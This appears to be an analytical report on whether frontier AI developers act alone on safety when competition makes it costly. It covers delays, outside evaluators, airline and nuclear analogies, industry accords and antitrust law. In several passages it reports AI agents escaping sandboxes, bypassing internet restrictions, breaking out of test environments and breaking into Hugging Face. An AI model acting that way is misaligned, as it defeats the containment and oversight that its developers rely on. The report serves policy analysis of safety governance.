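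The evaluators also held the company back the least of the three steps, since they do not slow a training run unless the company acts on what they find. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now work inside Anthropic. In October the company gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Amodei's stated reason was that nobody can verify a promise to slow down without such access. He also asked governments to require the same of other developers, so he chose the step partly for its effect on rivals.

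At the end of November, Amodei announced steps that could put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company needed the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" given how close the companies are to one another. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that smaller research projects continued and that Amodei expected them to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

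Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei described the wait as an experiment and wants a law to require a longer one, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project compared these measures using the group's model of AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he estimates that the late start to pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is far below six weeks because research continues in the meantime. Amodei and Lifland are also measuring different things, since one model can arrive several weeks late without much delaying a dangerous ability, which depends on the whole research programme.

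The waiting period has a larger effect in Lifland's estimates because it applies again to each new model. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these medians are very uncertain.

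The table puts the estimates into Gan's formula for one of three evenly matched developers, assuming only that developer accepts the delay. It uses the delay to the automation of white-collar work for the waiting periods.

| Measure taken by one developer | Estimated delay | Its chance of winning the prize |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 33.3% |
| Pretraining starts six weeks late while research continues | 2 to 3 days | 33.2% |
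| 14-day wait for each new model | About 4 weeks | 31.8% |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | 3.5 to 5 months | 25.6% to 27.8% |

On these figures, the measures Anthropic adopted would together set it back by less than two percentage points, while the wait Amodei wants lawmakers to impose would set back a company acting alone by about six to eight. The comparison depends on two speculative models and leaves out customers lost before the race ends, but it helps explain why a company might try the short wait alone and ask for a law requiring the long one.

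*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is a gain of about $105 billion. Some investors may have been buying because of weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption using AI. Others may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be unusually powerful. The rise is evidence against the idea that investors punish any announcement of restraint, but it does not show that they welcomed this one.

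In a separate decision, the one with the most direct effect on sales, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because its misuse filters were not good enough for those models. It had also restricted its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing. Johnson quotes Amodei calling such delays "costly", but Amodei gave no figures and did not mention rivals when explaining the delays.

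The cost depends on how long the pause lasts and how old the company's current products become. Rojas points out that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and kept all its existing models on sale. Three weeks later, a customer would have had little reason to leave. A rough precedent came in June 2026, when the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic's revenue still rose 45% in the following quarter. But the government then restricted OpenAI's models too, so the episode is weak evidence of what happens when only one company is absent from the market.

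### How rivals responded

Sam Altman responded to the offer of embedded evaluators the same day. He agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and wrote that OpenAI would "do the same". *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his post. OpenAI announced agreements with evaluators about two months later. Parekh reports that the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind also publicly backed Amodei's call for a slower pace on the day of the offer. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had opposed slowing down two days earlier. Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies in the race, so it would lose sales if they all slowed down.

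OpenAI had already interrupted its own work for a different reason. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for running models that developers do not yet trust. On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed restrictions on its internet access and contacted a public chatbot. Five days later, OpenAI announced that it had stopped training and testing its newest generation of models.

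*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Today (北京商报), reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes of the breach and that reviewers received it three minutes later. The company decided to start a new training run with more alignment measures rather than resume the affected one. ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers stayed available, so the pause did not directly interrupt sales.

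OpenAI later wrote that this pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The claim is plausible, because the company gave up a training run as well as time. But OpenAI was responding to a failure. If it had carried on and a similar agent had done serious damage, it could have lost far more through lawsuits and government intervention. The pause is therefore good evidence that a developer will stop when it discovers a specific danger, but weaker evidence that it will stop as a precaution while its rivals continue.

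On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and that a company prove its safeguards before passing each limit. According to Constantin, they argue that cautious companies would otherwise fall behind. They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

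These responses differ roughly as one would expect if rivals copy the less burdensome measures. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment on evaluators but responded to the delay with a proposal that would apply to all companies. It may be too early to judge, though, because Anthropic announced the delay and the waiting period only a few days ago, and OpenAI took two months to follow through even on the evaluators, which it had promised immediately.

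### Whether companies act alone only when it is cheap

Most of the cases fit the view that developers act alone mainly when they lose little by it. Anthropic brought in outside evaluators on its own but left limits on speed for the whole industry to adopt together. It adopted a 14-day wait and asked lawmakers for one at least four times as long. Its safety policy commits it to delay only while it has a lead over its rivals.

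The timing of the training delay also limited how far it set Anthropic back against its rivals. RogerDearnaley, commenting on the LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), notes that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn because of its safety problems. If two leading rivals each lose six weeks, neither falls behind the other, although Google and the Chinese developers may gain on both. Another commenter wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, in which case the pause would have barely delayed its work. The embedded evaluators could check this, if their access covers training schedules.

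Even a company with no rivals would take the cheap precautions first, so a preference for them does not prove that competition is responsible. If competition is responsible, a developer should accept longer delays when its lead is large and shorter ones when its rivals are close. Anthropic's policy adopts that principle, but no recorded case yet shows the company lengthening or shortening a delay because its lead had changed.

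A company that refuses to stop alone isn't necessarily being selfish. RogerDearnaley gives an example in which AI development has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads it and 60% if a rival does. In that case, Anthropic would make the world less safe by dropping out.

The same figures also apply to shorter delays. By Gan's formula, arriving six weeks late lowers the chance of winning by about 2.3 percentage points for one of three evenly matched developers. If the chance of a good outcome is 80% when Anthropic wins and 60% when a rival wins, this delay lowers the overall chance by about 0.45 points. Anthropic would make up for that if it used the six weeks to raise the 80% to about 81.5%. After a year's delay, it would need to reach 99.5%. A company that believed these numbers would accept a short delay on its own but reject a long one, even if it cared nothing for profit.

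This reasoning depends on the assumption that Anthropic is much safer than its rivals, which every developer has a motive to believe about itself. It also assumes that rivals do not become more careful when Anthropic slows down. Amodei argues in his case for a race to the top that they do, to some extent even when the careful company is not in the lead. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes this as a reason to doubt that Anthropic needs to stay in front. If Mowshowitz is right, the company could delay longer than the calculation allows.

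Some decisions fit the small-cost view less well. According to Beijing Business Today, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work after its models broke out of test environments in the summer. Nolan reports that it later moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, and that it is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These are small numbers in a workforce of about 5,000, but if Anthropic had at most 170 safety staff in the spring, as Olson's rough estimate implies, the latest transfers alone would increase that number by more than half. They also take people directly from capability research and, unlike a six-week delay, have no fixed end.

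Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was also expensive, though it concerned what customers may do with the models rather than the speed of development. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced by circumstances.

The small-cost view would look much weaker if a developer kept up a burdensome safety measure while a close rival moved ahead. For example, Anthropic might adopt the 60-day wait without a law requiring it, or hold back a finished model after OpenAI had released a better one. The view would gain support if Anthropic dropped the 14-day wait as soon as a rival caught up. The pretraining delay may be the first test, because Amodei has said Anthropic will extend it if progress on safety and security is not satisfactory by January.

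## Evidence from airlines, nuclear power and polluting industries

A few decisions by three or four AI companies are too small a sample to show how competition usually affects safety. Airlines, factories and nuclear power stations have decades of records on accidents, costs and sales. Researchers have used them to study two questions that also arise for AI: whether financial pressure makes companies less safe, and whether companies under strict rules lose business to rivals under looser ones.

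### Airline profits and accidents

An airline can save money by cutting maintenance, shortening training or keeping old aircraft, and its passengers will rarely notice. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) tested whether less profitable airlines have more accidents, using records from 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. An accident meant a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. Rose compared each year's accidents with the airline's operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) from the previous year, so that the cost of an accident could not explain the low profits.

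The analysis used a Poisson model, which suits counts of rare events. The model multiplies an airline's number of flights by an accident rate that depends on its profits, experience, routes and average flight length, and adjusts for conditions in each year. An airline with a margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher had about 7.4% fewer accidents. At the rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

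This estimate narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The estimate became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own record over the years. That is evidence against the most obvious alternative explanation, that some airlines have managers who are good at both safety and making money.

The effect was strongest at small airlines. When Rose compared each airline with its own record, the same rise in margin went with roughly 20% fewer accidents at small airlines, 13% fewer at medium ones and 5% fewer at large ones, though the figure for large airlines could easily be due to chance. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to borrow, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US safety regulator, may watch them more closely.

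Later studies differ on how general the link is. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, also found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, especially small regional ones. Fardnia, Kaspereit and colleagues (2020) found the same for 110 airlines in 26 countries. But Wang, Hofer and Dresner (2013), in *Financial condition, safety investment and accident propensity in the US airline industry*, found that safety spending reduced accidents and that an airline's finances affected neither its safety spending nor its accidents.

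*Flying safe* (Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, 2025) studied airlines in 70 countries and found that the more profitable ones had fewer accidents. When the analysis also accounted for the qualifications, workload and turnover of directors and chief executives, the estimated effect of profit shrank by about nine-tenths and was no longer statistically significant. Airlines that spent more on maintenance still had fewer accidents. The fuller analysis covers 489 annual records, compared with 2,350 in the simpler one, so part of the change may come from the different set of airlines.

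The relationship between financial results and safety may not be linear. Brigham Young University (BYU) describes a study by Peter Madsen of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007, which found that accident risk was highest when an airline was close to its profit target. For every 10% that results differed from the target in either direction, an accident became 7% less likely. Madsen's explanation is that people take risks to reach a goal they have almost met, often without realising it. OpenAI's hurried testing of GPT-4o before Google's conference fits this account better than the idea that only struggling companies take risks with safety, since OpenAI was one of the leading AI companies.

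None of these studies isolates competition, because an airline can lose money for many other reasons. Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic pressures on airlines' safety performance*, examined fuel prices, which affect every airline at once. In US data from 1990 to 2014, a 10% rise in fuel prices was followed three months later by 8% to 9% more accidents and serious incidents. Violations of workplace safety rules also rose with fuel prices, but employees' satisfaction did not fall, which suggests that the cause was managers' decisions more than stress among staff. The link to accidents is somewhat fragile, since it disappears if the analysis uses a shorter delay. If it is right, companies cut safety when costs rise even though their rivals face the same increase, and a common rule that only equalised their costs would not stop them.

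A more direct test of competition came in 1978, when the US government stopped controlling airline fares and routes but kept its safety rules. Rose found no increase in accident risk after the change, despite the pressure of price competition. Raghavan and Rhoades, using data from a longer period, found that accidents per departure had risen since 1978. Stamolampros found slightly fewer accidents when the market became more concentrated, but the effect was not significant at the 5% level. Competition therefore seems to have done limited damage to airline safety, at least with a strong regulator in place.

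Customers put less pressure on airlines to be safe than one might expect. Borenstein and Zimmerman, whose work Stamolampros reviews, found that a crash cost an airline an average of only 1% of its stock-market value, or $4.5 million, far less than it cost society. After an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, other airlines that flew DC-10s gained market share. Savage, in a chapter on airline competition, concludes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety. This suggests that AI customers are unlikely to punish a developer for skipping safety tests, since they have never heard of the tests, whereas crashes make the news.

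People know less about the dangers of AI than about those of flying. The airlines in Rose's data averaged 1.3 accidents a year each, so their managers, insurers and regulators could see whether safety standards were falling. Nobody has a comparable rate for catastrophic AI accidents, and a developer could cut safety work to prevent them for years without any visible effect. Many AI safety methods are also immature, whereas airlines know which precautions work.

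Airlines and AI developers also face different commercial pressures. An airline that grounds an aircraft for repairs loses some fares but can fly the same route the next day. An AI developer that delays a model may lose customers and research time to a rival. Low profits are not the main pressure on a company as rich as Anthropic, so the airline evidence may be a better guide to smaller developers that are short of money.

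### Strict pollution rules and competing producers

Pollution rules provide a closer test of the second question, because they often differ between neighbouring countries, states and counties. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviews studies of how these differences affected trade, the location of factories, jobs, productivity and innovation. It considers competitive effects only where rules differ. Two competitors under identical rules may both earn less, but neither gains an advantage over the other. This is the main argument for a common rule in AI.

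Economists have two opposing predictions about the effects of environmental rules. According to the pollution haven hypothesis, strict rules raise costs and gradually push dirty industries towards places with weaker ones. According to the Porter hypothesis, which the business scholar Michael Porter developed with Claas van der Linde in 1995, well-chosen rules can lead companies to invent cleaner and more efficient methods, and the savings can more than cover the cost of complying.

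The evidence gives some support to the pollution haven hypothesis, but most of the effects are small. One study in the review, of trade between 42 countries, found that a 10% wider gap in energy prices raised imports from the country with cheaper energy by 0.2%. Energy prices explained only 0.01% of the variation in trade, since wages, transport, materials and skills matter far more to most manufacturers.

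Losses were larger where businesses could easily move. Differences in rules between American states had no consistent effect on where companies built factories. Within New York State, however, counties under strict air-quality rules attracted nearly 63% fewer relocating plants than other counties. These results are compatible because a company choosing between neighbouring counties finds similar workers, suppliers and customers in both, so the rules can determine which it chooses.

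Another study estimated that American counties under strict air-quality rules lost about 590,000 jobs between 1972 and 1987, or 3.4% of the country's manufacturing employment. Some of those jobs probably moved to other counties. Existing plants in strict counties were less likely to close. Dechezleprêtre and Sato suggest that tough rules for new factories may have protected existing ones from new competitors, so a rule can help some of the companies it covers.

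Europe's carbon market, which covers about 12,000 installations, raised average material and fuel costs in the power, cement and steel sectors by an estimated 5% to 8%. OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts* summarises a study, co-written by Dechezleprêtre, which found that the market reduced carbon emissions by 10% between 2005 and 2012 and had either insignificant or positive effects on companies' economic results. This is good evidence that fears of the market ruining companies were exaggerated, but many companies received free emission permits, which reduced their costs.

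### Whether rules can pay for themselves

An obvious objection to the Porter hypothesis is that companies should not need a law to make them adopt profitable technology. One answer is that every company prefers to wait, because the first to adopt a new method pays for mistakes that later ones learn from. A rule that makes them all switch at once can end the delay.

Dechezleprêtre and Sato conclude that environmental rules lead to more innovation in clean technology, but that the benefits to regulated companies do not appear large enough to outweigh their costs. Some results that seem to support Porter may have another explanation. Oil refineries around Los Angeles faced some of the strictest air-pollution rules in the United States without losing jobs, and may have gained a few. But they may have needed the extra workers to run pollution controls, which would make the new jobs a cost to the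 refineries rather than a gain in efficiency.

Anthropic's misuse filters show both the promise and the limits of the idea for AI. The company's research made the filters far cheaper to run, and a rule requiring such filters might have led several companies to look for savings sooner. But Anthropic found the savings without a rule, and the cheaper filters still add to its costs.

American paper mills, steelworks and oil refineries spent about 1% of their revenue to comply with environmental rules in 2005, compared with 0.4% for manufacturing as a whole. The earlier estimate put Anthropic's spending on safety computing at 1.7% to 3.3% of its revenue, excluding salaries. These shares are similar enough to suggest that a developer could sustain ordinary safety spending without falling behind its competitors.

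The comparison is much weaker for delays. Pollution controls raise the price of steel slightly, but a buyer does not care whether the steelmaker developed its process six weeks before a competitor. A steelmaker that falls behind can also catch up later, whereas some AI leaders believe the first company to automate AI research will pull away from the rest. Customers can switch between AI models without building a new factory or paying for freight, so the large effect in New York State may be more relevant than the small effects on international trade.

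A company that acts alone is also more exposed to competition than one in a strictly regulated country. A German steelmaker under European rules still competes on equal terms with other European producers, while an AI developer that restrains itself alone has an extra cost that none of its rivals share. Studies of pollution may also understate what strict rules would have cost important exporters, because governments sometimes exempt them.

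### How nuclear operators policed one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident. That December, on the recommendation of a presidential panel, American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, attribute much of the industry's later improvement to INPO. They quote Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, who told other utility chiefs that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Other fuels could replace nuclear power, so one more accident might lead the public to demand that every plant close.

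INPO sends teams to examine a plant's equipment, procedures, staff and management. It carried out more than 1,200 of these reviews between 1980 and 2010, an average of over 16 per plant. It also grades the plants from one to five and shows the results to all the chief executives at a private annual meeting. One executive called this "management by embarrassment". The best performers receive praise and a plaque, and the worst have to discuss their problems in front of their peers.

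INPO originally sent its written reports to the whole industry. Rees found in *Hostages of Each Other*, the main history of INPO, that inspectors softened their wording because utility chiefs worried about the consequences. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and its chief executive later said that this made discussions more candid. The secrecy also left the public with less information to judge how well the industry was policing itself.

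INPO could not legally close a plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, repeated inspections found that managers were not enforcing standards. INPO's president sent a stern letter to the owner's chief executive, but little changed. INPO then formed an industry panel, and the panel's harsh criticism led the company's board to push its top managers into early retirement. The new managers carried out the reforms, and safety and reliability improved.

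Utilities also had to listen to INPO because it was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency with about 4,000 staff that could shut a plant down. Insurance added financial pressure. Devanney, who writes a newsletter on nuclear power, argues that federal law in effect made the plants one another's insurers, because they would share the bill for a major accident. He adds that a plant outside INPO would have found it nearly impossible to get insurance.

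American reactors produced less than 50% of their potential output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. Unplanned shutdowns also became less common, especially at the plants most prone to them. Not all of this improvement was due to INPO, since the NRC also changed its oversight, experienced operators took over more plants, and state regulators began to reward owners for higher output. Safety and profit were also unusually well aligned, because a plant that avoids emergency shutdowns sells more electricity.

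That alignment can fail when speed or output becomes very valuable. Regulated electricity prices long limited what a utility could gain by taking risks, but some plants now sell into open markets. Taylor and Wolak note that the price in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011, while a reactor cost about $15 per megawatt-hour to run. At a normal price of $55, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $40,000 an hour above its running costs. At $3,000 it earns almost $3 million, which gives its operator a strong reason to postpone a repair. AI developers that expect a large prize for finishing first face a similar temptation, and for much longer than a price spike lasts.

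### Whether AI developers could copy the institute

AI developers share some interest in avoiding accidents, as Anthropic's prospectus acknowledges, but an accident at one developer may hurt the others less than an accident at one nuclear utility would hurt the rest. Taylor and Wolak argue that banks never policed one another as the utilities did, partly because the economy cannot do without finance, which limits any backlash against the whole industry. As more businesses come to depend on AI, developers may expect the same protection.

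Peer review would also be harder. Nuclear utilities mostly served separate regions and used similar technology, so an engineer from another company was more a colleague than a competitor. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training methods could learn Anthropic's most valuable secrets. Embedded evaluators from outside organisations partly solve this, but they lack the authority of a group of rival chief executives. INPO could also rank plants by measures such as emergency shutdowns, which happen often enough to allow comparison. AI developers have no agreed measure of the risk that a model will deceive its overseers.

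There are so few frontier developers that a handful of inspection teams could cover them all, whereas 101 utilities owned shares in American nuclear plants in 1991. But an American institute would have no power over Chinese developers, whose accidents could still damage the reputation of American ones. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan, several European countries decided to give up nuclear power.

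A club of AI developers would also have weaker financial and legal backing. Developers do not insure one another against a catastrophe, and Anthropic doubts that the insurance industry could cover one. No American agency licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors, although the government showed in June 2026 that it can stop their sale. The club could therefore criticise a careless member but would have little to threaten it with. A presidential commission considered a similar institute for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

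The utilities also shared the danger of an accident before 1979, but they founded INPO only after one happened. AI developers have already had models break into outside systems, and several have responded by giving evaluators access. They may accept inspection by their competitors only after a much more frightening event.

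## Voluntary agreements among developers and the limits set by competition law

Rival developers could agree on common duties without waiting for a law or a disaster. An agreement protects a careful company only if it covers all the serious rivals, sets duties that someone can check, and penalizes developers that break them.

The number of developers that join an agreement matters because a rival that stays out gains from whatever the members give up. Under Gan's formula for the final prize, each of three evenly matched developers has a 33.3% chance of winning. If one accepts a three-month delay alone, its chance falls to 28.5%. If one of its rivals accepts the same delay, each of the two has a 30.7% chance and the third developer has 38.5%. Signing up one of the two rivals therefore removes less than half of the first developer's disadvantage.

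Checks and penalties work together. In the two-company example with no reward for safety, a company that secretly skips safety while its rival invests gets 10 points instead of 8. If *q* is the chance that someone catches it and *F* is the penalty, keeping the promise pays only if

*q* × *F* > 2.

If a company that breaks the agreement has a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed 4 points to deter it. If the chance is 10%, the penalty must exceed 20 points, twice what the company earns in total, so taking all its earnings would not be enough. Promises about inexpensive safeguards need much weaker enforcement because a company gains little by breaking them.

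### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made safety commitments to the White House. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* notes that the commitments were non-binding and applied only to future models more capable than those already available. Eight more companies had joined by September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

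*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) graded 16 signatories on public evidence. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over 50%. On protecting the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The low scores may partly reflect secrecy, since a company could protect its models well and say little about it. But a company's promise does little to reassure its rivals if outsiders cannot see that the company is keeping it.

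*AI companies promised the White House to self regulate* reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit meant to encourage discussion and action on AI safety, after signing the White House commitments. The forum gives competitors a useful place to compare methods, but membership does not stop a company from cutting its safety budget.

The commitments made in Seoul in 2024 covered a wider range of developers. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* lists xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, among the 16 signatories. They promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said they had also committed not to develop or release a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

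Many developers kept the promise to publish, which is easy to check. METR found twelve with published policies by December 2025. The promise to stop is much harder to enforce, because each company decides for itself which risks are too high and a third of those twelve policies set no conditions for halting development. Signing also did little to guarantee a safety team. xAI, for example, had two or three safety staff for most of the following year.

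### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The most recent agreement followed a lunch at the White House on 29 September 2026. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it: Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI.

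Zuckerberg drafted the text. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that the idea came from Zuckerberg's conversation with Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then discussed it with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch.

The signatories commit to four layers of controls and audits, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length. The Accord originally had no timetable, but on 3 December the companies and the White House agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

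| Layer | What each company promises | Date agreed in December | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards must be |
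| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 | The team's size, budget and powers |
| External auditor | Have an independent organisation assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, and when the audit must finish |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive reports from the staff and auditors and see that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | What happens if the company does not fix them |

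The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. They said they would carry out the steps whether or not a law required it, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026).

The Accord covers US developers fairly well. It includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which compete directly to build frontier models. The heads of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed, although both had signed in 2023 and 2024. No Chinese developer is a party. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president ruled out such cooperation at about the same time, despite progress at his summit with Xi. The absence of Chinese developers matters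 little for an internal audit, which barely slows a company down, but it would matter a lot for a long pause.

Outsiders can only partly check whether companies meet these duties. They can see whether a company has hired an auditor, but the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose one developer tests each model for a month and blocks its release if it fails, while another tests for two days and only records the result. Both companies could pass the audit, because both sets of controls could be working as designed. Common standards would solve this problem, but the standards due in January are internal. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, so rivals may not learn about a failure either.

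Penalties are the weakest part of the agreement. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Breaking it would still carry some risk, because the chief executives signed in public and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor could face a lawsuit, but one that hired a cheap auditor with little access probably could not.

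The Accord sets no limit on the speed of development and no minimum safety share of staff, computing power or budget, so under Gan's model it would not slow the race. A company could satisfy the second layer without any safety researchers, by having a few compliance staff check that existing tests took place.

Even so, the Accord could change practices at the companies that had done the least. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit outside evaluators before they signed, so the third layer added little to their commitments. An outside audit and an internal safety team would be a much larger change for xAI.

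An internal team also needs the power to delay a launch. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI disregarded staff warnings about the security of its models, months before its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to emails the newspaper saw, executives wanted faster testing. OpenAI's staff had noticed the problem but seem to have lacked authority. The Accord says that companies must "empower" their internal teams, but leaves each company to decide what that means.

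### Compliance so far

In October, Trump announced a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). When it started work, it told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The first deadlines it has set are in December.

OpenAI's November agreements with four outside organisations are the clearest action so far in line with the Accord, and Anthropic's evaluators were also at work by then. Both companies made their promises before the signing, so these steps are weak evidence that the Accord changed their behaviour. The auditors that Meta and xAI hire, and the access those auditors get, will be better evidence. But a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined anything.

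In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the Accord as a path towards an industry standard but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered. It is reasonable to judge a one-page agreement as a first step, and Zuckerberg himself called it a start. But the Accord lacks the provisions that would protect a company that spends more on safety than its rivals. For example, if Anthropic doubled its safety computing, the Accord would not require any other signatory to increase its spending.

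### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Developers could try to fill these gaps by agreeing to limit the pace of development, but American law restricts what competitors may agree. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those between competitors to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

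If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to release a new model before June, their customers would get fewer products, and get them later. A court might well see that as a limit on output. A shared method of testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon is much safer legally, because each company can still compete on price, quality and release date. A common waiting period before companies use a new model for research carries a legal risk somewhere between the two. It gives them time for safety checks but also delays better products, and a court would want to know whether safety or delay was the main purpose.

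An agreement that suppresses competition may be illegal even if its intentions are good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional rule that barred engineers from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is beneficial, and competitors may not decide that their market is an exception.

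That defence closely resembles the race-to-the-bottom argument. Developers who told a court that they had agreed to slow down because competition was making AI unsafe would risk the same answer. They would have a better chance with a narrower argument, for example that a common security standard helps customers compare and trust products.

Competition law can also keep companies from agreeing to delay safety measures. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled without a trial. AI developers could do something similar by agreeing that none of them would introduce an expensive safeguard until all were ready. Such an agreement would spare a careful company any competitive disadvantage, but it would also have stopped Anthropic from bringing in evaluators before its rivals did. An agreement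 that sets a minimum safety standard and lets any company exceed it avoids this problem.

A safety agreement is more effective when it includes every major developer and can detect and punish violations. These features also make it look more like a cartel, because price-fixing works best when every major seller takes part and the group can catch and punish members who secretly cut prices. If developers checked one another's chip records and release plans, they would learn what they need to coordinate prices and launches. Outside evaluators reduce this danger because they can report whether a company kept its promise without giving its rivals the details.

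Punishing a developer that breaks an agreement is harder. If xAI broke a joint limit on training, for example, the other signatories could ask Nvidia to stop selling it chips. That threat would be powerful, but competitors who organise a boycott of a rival face serious legal risk. A government can impose a penalty without that risk, which is one reason to prefer binding statutes for the most burdensome duties.

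### The subscribers' lawsuit and the request for a waiver

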